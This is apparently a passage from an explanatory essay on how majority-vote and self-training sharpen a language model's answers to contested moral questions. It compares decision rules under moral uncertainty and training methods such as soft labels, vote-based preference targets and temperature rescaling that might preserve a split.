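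Uncertainty can also help an agent choose well. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan has medicine that she could give to a human or a chimpanzee. She thinks giving all of it to either one has a 50% chance of being right and a 50% chance of being deeply wrong. Splitting it would certainly be slightly wrong, but they consider this the sensible choice because it avoids the risk of a deep wrong. If Susan had talked herself into certainty about who should get the medicine, she would have had no reason to split it.

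### When one side has more at stake

My Favourite Theory ignores how much is at stake. The main alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness means how good an option is according to a given moral theory. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025) gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$EC(A) = \sum_{i} P(T_i)\, c_i(A)$$

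Here $P(T_i)$ is the person's credence in theory $T_i$, meaning how probable they think it is, and $c_i(A)$ is the choiceworthiness of option $A$ according to that theory. Supporters argue that we should handle moral uncertainty the way decision theory handles uncertainty about facts.

The two rules can give different answers to the exam question. Suppose an agent gives 55% credence to a view that stresses protecting the public and 45% to one that stresses loyalty. Few people rely on the certificate the exam leads to, so on the first view, reporting has only a modest benefit. The friend would lose a career, so on the second view, reporting is a serious betrayal. The scores in the table are invented.

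| Option | Protection view | Loyalty view | Expected score at 55/45 | Expected score at 99/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 10 | 0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Do not report | 0 | 40 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| Talk to the friend first | 8 | 36 | 20.6 | 8.3 |

My Favourite Theory recommends reporting at both levels of credence. Maximising expected choiceworthiness recommends talking to the friend first at 55/45 and ranks reporting last of the three options. At 99/1 it recommends reporting, although the stakes are the same. In a choice between only the first two options, the loyalty view's stakes must be 1.22 times as large as the protection view's to outweigh it at 55/45, and 99 times as large at 99/1. Sharpening could therefore make an agent disregard a serious moral risk even if its developer wanted it to weigh the stakes.

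This example treats vote shares as credences in moral theories, which they may not be. A model's arguments may already reflect the stakes, in which case weighing the stakes again would count them twice. A vote also counts only verdicts, not the reasons for them, so it is closer to My Favourite Option, which picks the option most likely to be right, than to My Favourite Theory. If three theories with 20% credence each recommend reporting and a fourth with 40% opposes it, My Favourite Option selects reporting even though My Favourite Theory selects not reporting.

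A deeper objection is that the scores of different theories may not be comparable. The table puts the loyalty view's 40 and the protection view's 10 on the same scale, but neither view determines how much public protection a betrayal is worth. If we divided the loyalty scores by ten, reporting would beat not reporting by 5.5 to 1.8, though talking to the friend first would still come out on top with 6.0. My Favourite Theory needs no such comparisons, which Gustafsson and Torpman count in its favour.

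But avoiding comparisons creates its own problem. Gustafsson later argued in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the rule can prescribe a series of choices that is worse, in expected moral value, than the opposite choices according to every theory the person finds at all credible. Gustafsson extends the argument to My Favourite Option and several other rules that avoid comparisons.

My Favourite Option can recommend a series of choices that is worse than doing nothing according to every theory the agent considers. Suppose an agent has equal credence in three moral theories and faces three decisions. In each decision, acting is slightly good (+1) according to two of the theories and very bad (−10) according to the third, which is a different theory each time. Acting is always the option most likely to be right, since theories with two thirds of the agent's credence favour it.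 But if the agent acts all three times, the total is −8 according to every theory, so doing nothing would have been better according to all of them. This result doesn't depend on comparing one theory's scores with another's. A model trained by a separate vote on each of the three decisions would learn to act every time.

### Voting on connected questions

Separate votes can also produce answers that contradict one another. This problem, the doctrinal paradox, first came up in law. Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, illustrates it with three of the nine votes in *Arizona v. Fulminante*, a US Supreme Court case about a confession. The law required a new trial if the confession was coerced and affected the outcome.

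| | Was the confession coerced? | Did it affect the outcome? | Should there be a new trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Justice 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Justice 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each justice's position is consistent. The majority's answers are not, since they accept both conditions for a new trial and then reject the trial.

The same thing can happen inside a model. Suppose that in a third of its lines of reasoning, the model concludes that you should report the friend, because the friend is likely to harm clients and people should report anyone who is. In another third, it accepts the danger but rejects the principle, and in the remaining third, it accepts the principle but doubts the danger. In both cases it concludes that you should not report the friend. If a program asks the model the three questions separately, the winning answers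 will be that the friend is likely to harm clients, that people should report anyone who is, and that you should not report the friend.

Before training, a user who asked the three questions in separate conversations would get this contradictory set about 30% of the time (two thirds cubed). If training sharpened each answer independently, the user would get it almost every time. In practice the same network answers all three questions, so training on one might shift the answers to the others and reduce the conflict, but the vote doesn't reward consistency between answers.

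Taking more samples may not help. In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List shows that as a group grows, the probability of a contradiction can approach either certainty or zero, depending on how its members' judgments are distributed. With the three equal groups of arguments above, more samples make the contradiction more likely. A better voting rule can't entirely remove the problem either. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) discuss their proof that no procedure satisfying certain minimal conditions always produces consistent collective judgments.

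One way to avoid the contradiction is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. Another is to vote only on the conclusion. In the exam example, the first method gives "report" and the second gives "do not report", from the same set of arguments. Internal Coherence Maximization avoids many such contradictions, but coherence alone doesn't show which of several coherent sets of values a model should have.

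## Training targets that keep the split

If neither a vote nor coherence justifies certainty about the exam question, a developer may want to train a model without removing the 45%. Some methods that look suitable preserve a different kind of uncertainty, and others still make the split more lopsided.

### Soft labels

A soft label gives each answer its share. With a 55/45 target, and $q$ as the model's probability of "report", the cross-entropy loss is

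$$L(q) = -0.55\ln q - 0.45\ln(1-q)$$

The derivative of the loss, $-0.55/q + 0.45/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q = 0.55$. The second derivative is positive everywhere, so this is the minimum. The loss there is 0.688, the entropy of the split. A model that puts 99% on "report" has a loss of 2.08 on this target, but only 0.01 on the hard label "report".

Each training step moves the log-odds in proportion to $0.55 - q$, so $q$ moves back toward 0.55 from either side, which does not happen in neutral self-training. This correction depends on a fixed target. If the developer re-estimates the shares from the latest model in every round, the target drifts too. An estimate from 64 samples has a standard error of about six percentage points, so it makes sense to measure the split carefully once, before training.

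Most of the evidence comes from small classifiers. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared soft labels with majority labels on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness, and classifying ambiguous photographs. Soft labels reduced the models' divergence from the annotators' vote shares by 13%, 16% and 32% respectively. The abstract gives 32% as the average reduction, but the paper's results average about 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence task and did not clearly change on the other two. The correlation between the models' uncertainty and human disagreement also rose but stayed weak, going from 0.13 to 0.28 on the sentence task.

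Soft labels can slightly reduce accuracy. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), a classifier's F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.616 with hard labels and 0.607 with the best soft labels.

Hard labels can also preserve the split if they are redrawn on each pass through the data. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) drew a new label for each photograph on every pass, in proportion to the human votes. For the exam question, this would mean training on "report" in about 55% of passes and "do not report" in the rest. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that the average gradient is the same as with a soft label. Measured against the human shares, the loss was 0.728 with majority labels, 0.510 with soft labels and 0.505 with redrawn labels. With only five votes per photograph, redrawn labels did somewhat better than soft ones (0.560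 versus 0.586). But when the researchers kept each drawn label for 50 passes, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669. This fits the finding by Sumit and colleagues that repeatedly fitting one sample sharpens a model.

Redrawn labels are especially useful for models that reason before answering. A 55/45 label on the answer token alone would teach the model to write "do not report" 45% of the time, even after arguing for reporting. Training on whole responses would make more sense, with 55% of them arguing for reporting and 45% against. A frozen copy of the original model would generate new responses for each pass.

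Evidence from language models is scarcer and more mixed. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) trained Llama-3.2 1B on the shares of people who chose each answer in US opinion surveys. On new questions, the model's average distance from the human shares fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Jo also found that training on answer shares from a quiz show damaged the model's creative abilities. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing method for training on survey shares. The method brought three of four open models closer to human opinion than prompting did, but for the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, the distance rose from 0.39 to 0.54.

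### Vote counts as preference targets

Preference training compares two responses, so its soft label is the probability that people prefer one to the other. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, estimate this probability from the number of votes for each response:

$$\text{target} = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

With $c = 1$, a vote of 101 to 9 gives a target of 0.91 and a vote of 15 to 14 gives 0.52. A vote of 5 to 3 on the exam question gives 0.60. The constant $c$ pulls the target towards one half, especially when there are few votes. Ordinary DPO would use a target of 1 in all three cases.

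This method, vote-based preference optimisation, still sharpens the model because its target is a preference probability, not an answer share. In the version built on DPO, the loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds between the two responses equals the log-odds of the target. Cho and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$. If we treat each answer as a single response, a target of 0.55 then multiplies the odds of "report" by $(0.55/0.45)^{10} \approx 7.4$, which raises its share of the model's answers from 55% to 90%. The 0.60 target from a 5–3 vote raises it from 55% to 98.6%. Only a target of 0.50 would leave the share unchanged.

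Real training may stop well before this optimum, and even at the optimum the odds are less extreme than under ordinary DPO, which pushes them up without limit. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare the trained models' responses with those from before preference training. For LLaMA 7B trained on Reddit votes, it preferred the new responses 51.8% of the time with vote-based targets and 42.1% with DPO. For a smaller model, the difference was only half a percentage point. These comparisons measure response quality, so they don't show what happened to the models' uncertainty.

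*Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes Anthropic's method for training a model on another model's feedback, shows how reasoning complicates soft labels. A feedback model received two responses and a principle, such as choosing the less harmful response. The probabilities it assigned to the two responses became the training target for a preference model, which supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. These soft labels gave much better results than hard ones.

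When the feedback model reasoned first, it usually stated which response was better, so the probabilities it assigned to the responses were close to 0% or 100%. Limiting them to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and a limit of 40% to 60% helped more. Without a limit, the trained model learned to give more extreme responses.

Suppose the feedback model's reasoning favours reporting in 55% of runs, and the model assigns 99% probability to its choice each time. Clamping turns these probabilities into labels of 0.60 or 0.40, which average 0.51. If every run favoured reporting, every label would be 0.60. Clamping reduces each label's effect on the preference model, since fitting a 60% label takes a reward gap of 0.41, compared with 4.6 for a 99% label. But it doesn't recover the 55/45 split. Averaging the unclamped probabilities would come close, but would require many runs of the feedback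 model per question.

### Changes to the training loop

Sumit and colleagues tested several ways to stop self-training from making a model overconfident. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. Focal loss gives a token less weight the more probable it already is, and truncated cross-entropy ignores tokens the model already gives more than 90% probability. They also tried changing the data by using each answer once, sampling two answers per question, or replacing half the model's answers with the dataset's reference answers.

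The table shows results on the same trivia and multiple-choice questions as before, with confidence again on the corrected scale. The ranking score, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, started at 0.711.

| Training | Entropy left after four rounds | Confidence minus accuracy after five rounds | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 40% | +4.9 points | 0.704 |
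| Single pass | 79% | −1.7 | 0.727 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 48% | −1.9 | 0.714 |
| Entropy bonus | 54% | 0.0 | 0.715 |
| Two samples per question, no top-p cut-off | 66% | −6.9 | 0.742 |
| Focal loss | 88% | −13.2 | 0.742 |
| Half reference answers | 297% | −19.0 | 0.720 |

A single pass, truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus each kept confidence close to accuracy. Two samples, focal loss and reference answers each left the model underconfident. None of the changes reduced accuracy by more than about a point.

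The entropy column is probably the better guide for the exam question, though it measures token entropy rather than vote share. The entropy bonus kept the model's confidence in line with its accuracy, but the entropy of its generated answers fell by nearly half.

Focal loss also changes the target. For a one-token answer at a common setting ($\gamma = 2$), the loss against a 55/45 target is lowest when the model predicts about 52/48, and repeated rounds of training on the model's own answers would move the split further towards 50/50. Training on two samples per question keeps the average target at 55/45, and the two samples include both answers about half the time. Reference answers can't be used here because the exam question has none.

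All these runs trained on unselected answers, so they don't show that the same changes would preserve a split when a majority vote selects the answers. If the vote removes every "do not report" response, even a single training pass contains only arguments for reporting. An entropy bonus would have to be very large to compensate. With a one-token answer and the hard label "report", the optimal probability of "report" is 99.995% with a bonus of weight 0.1 and 78% with a bonus of weight 1. This optimum doesn't depend on the starting split, so a question that began at 95% would also end at 78% with the larger bonus.

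### Why rescaling cannot restore the split

Sumit and colleagues undid most of the change in confidence after training by adjusting the temperature. In each round, they chose the temperature at which the model's average entropy on unlabelled questions matched that of the calibrated starting model. After focal loss, this reduced the calibration error from 0.147 to 0.094, close to the 0.091 they got by using the correct answers. It also preserved the improvement in ranking.

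Matching the average doesn't restore individual questions, though, because no single adjustment can separate questions that training has moved to the same probability. Suppose the exam question began at 55% "report" and a clearer question, about reporting a surgeon who operates while drunk, began at 95%, and training moved both to 99%. Temperature divides the log-odds, so a temperature of about 23 returns the exam question to 55% but takes the surgeon question to 55% as well. A temperature of 1.56 puts both at 95%. Matching the original average entropy puts both at about 84%, which is too high for the exam question and too low for the surgeon question.

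Rescaling can fail even before the two probabilities become equal. One round of voting with $\beta = 0.5$ adds 2 to the log-odds of both questions, which raises them to 90% and 99.3%. A temperature that returns the exam question to 55% lowers the surgeon question to 61%, far below its original 95%, because dividing the log-odds cannot undo the addition for both questions at once. If "do not report" won the vote by chance, no temperature can make "report" the more probable answer again.

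Jo observed a similar limit when comparing an untrained model's answers with opinion surveys. Using one temperature for all questions reduced the average distance between the model's shares and the human shares from 0.22 to 0.17, and using a separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11. But choosing these required the human shares for every question. Similarly, to restore a model's original splits, a developer needs to have recorded them before training.

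### Skipping questions with close votes

A simpler approach is to leave close questions out of training. ScPO and SCRL already do this for some votes, but with small samples many near-ties still get through. If the model answered each question 200 times, and a question were kept only when the leading answer had at least 65% of the votes, a question with an underlying 55/45 split would be kept only about 0.3% of the time.

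The training rule has to exclude a contested question completely. *RESTRAIN* (2025), a method for training on unlabelled reasoning problems, gives less weight to questions with low agreement and penalises every response when agreement falls below a threshold. This may discourage unreliable reasoning in mathematics, but on a moral question it would penalise the arguments on both sides.

Training on other questions can change the model's answer to the exam question, even if the exam question never appears in training. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. They left out all questions about work and family, but the models came to favour the trained side on those topics about as strongly as on the topics they were trained on. The effect also spread from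 multiple-choice questions to written answers.

Majority-vote training on clear questions could have a similar effect. If most of those questions favour protecting the public over loyalty to a friend, the model might apply the same priority to the exam question. Dierking and colleagues trained on one side only, so a mixed set would probably have a weaker effect. Adding some close questions with fixed soft labels might work better than skipping them, since the labels would correct the model whenever other training shifted its answers. No study has tested this on contested moral questions.

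Skipping questions with close votes also has a drawback in mathematics, where those questions often produce the largest gains. A developer could apply the rule only to value questions, but would then need a reliable way to identify them.

### Giving different verdicts or describing the disagreement

So far, keeping the split has meant that the model says "report" to 55 users in 100 and "do not report" to the other 45, so each user still sees only one side. The model could instead tell every user that people disagree and give the case for each answer.

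Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish two aims. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. It has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public considers acceptable. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but for someone deciding whether to report a friend, a description of the disagreement is usually more helpful than an answer picked at random.

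Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and presenting two sides can suggest that they have equal support when they don't. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that language models struggle with this. Describing both options also doesn't settle whether an agent should send a complaint.

Models are poor at describing their own splits unaided. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether a model could summarise the range of answers it would give. They showed a second model either the summary or 50 sampled answers, and checked whether it could fill in missing words in new answers equally well from each. Even advanced reasoning models did badly when they wrote the summary directly, but summarising several sampled answers worked well.

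Such summaries could serve as training targets for the exam question. A target could give both arguments and say that the model favours reporting slightly more often. Even if training made the model certain to produce this response, the low entropy would be harmless because the response itself would describe the disagreement. The stated shares could become outdated as the model changed, so a developer would have to measure them again.

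Models often fail at distributional pluralism as well. Wu and colleagues use the term "majority-default collapse" for a model's tendency to concentrate on one answer when a substantial share of the population supports others. In 57% of the 28,763 country and question pairs they examined, no answer had more than 60% support. To reduce the collapse, they have a model answer from several perspectives within each of many demographic groups, then average the results. Across four models and two sets of questions, this reduced the distance from survey results by 8% to 26% compared with an earlier method. Most of the improvement came on questions without a clear majority. The method requires many model calls and may reproduce stereotypes about the groups.

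Developers can also write a desired mix into the training objective. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from a chosen distribution of perspectives. For a single question, the optimal log-odds are a weighted average of the target's log-odds and the log-odds that the reward would produce without this penalty. If training without the penalty would give 99/1 and the target is 55/45, equal weights give 92/8. Bringing the result down to about 65/35 requires putting 90% of the weight on the target.

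In practice, Dierking and colleagues apply the penalty to all relevant questions together, because estimating the mix for each one would take many samples. A model could therefore meet a 55/45 target by always favouring one side on 55% of questions and the other side on the rest. They consider the pooled target arguably more natural, since users care about the range of views across conversations. But pooling would not stop the model from becoming certain about the exam question.

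### Whose split to keep

Soft labels can preserve the model's own split or match a population's. If a survey found that 70% of people would report the friend, the first kind of label would keep the model at 55/45, and the second would train it to put 70% on reporting.

The model's split is convenient because anyone with access to the model can measure it. But it may come from the choice of training conversations or the order of the options, and it is a poor guide to human disagreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched people's judgments of real dilemmas when most people agreed, but did not capture the range of views when people were divided. The best reason to keep the model's split is that training that adds no information about the exam question shouldn't make the model more certain of the answer.

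Matching a population adds outside information, but someone has to choose the population. Students, patients and examiners might split very differently on the exam question. Even then, the target is only an estimate, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A random survey of 200 people that found a 55/45 split would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

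Combining groups also requires choosing how to weight them. Wu and colleagues got slightly more accurate estimates by weighting every demographic group equally than by weighting groups by size, apparently because the model's estimates for larger groups were worse. They warn that this doesn't make equal weighting a general rule of fairness. Surveys also count people who have barely thought about the question.

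If the training target describes the disagreement, the developer doesn't need to decide whether "report" should have 55% or 70%, but still has to judge whether both answers deserve serious consideration.
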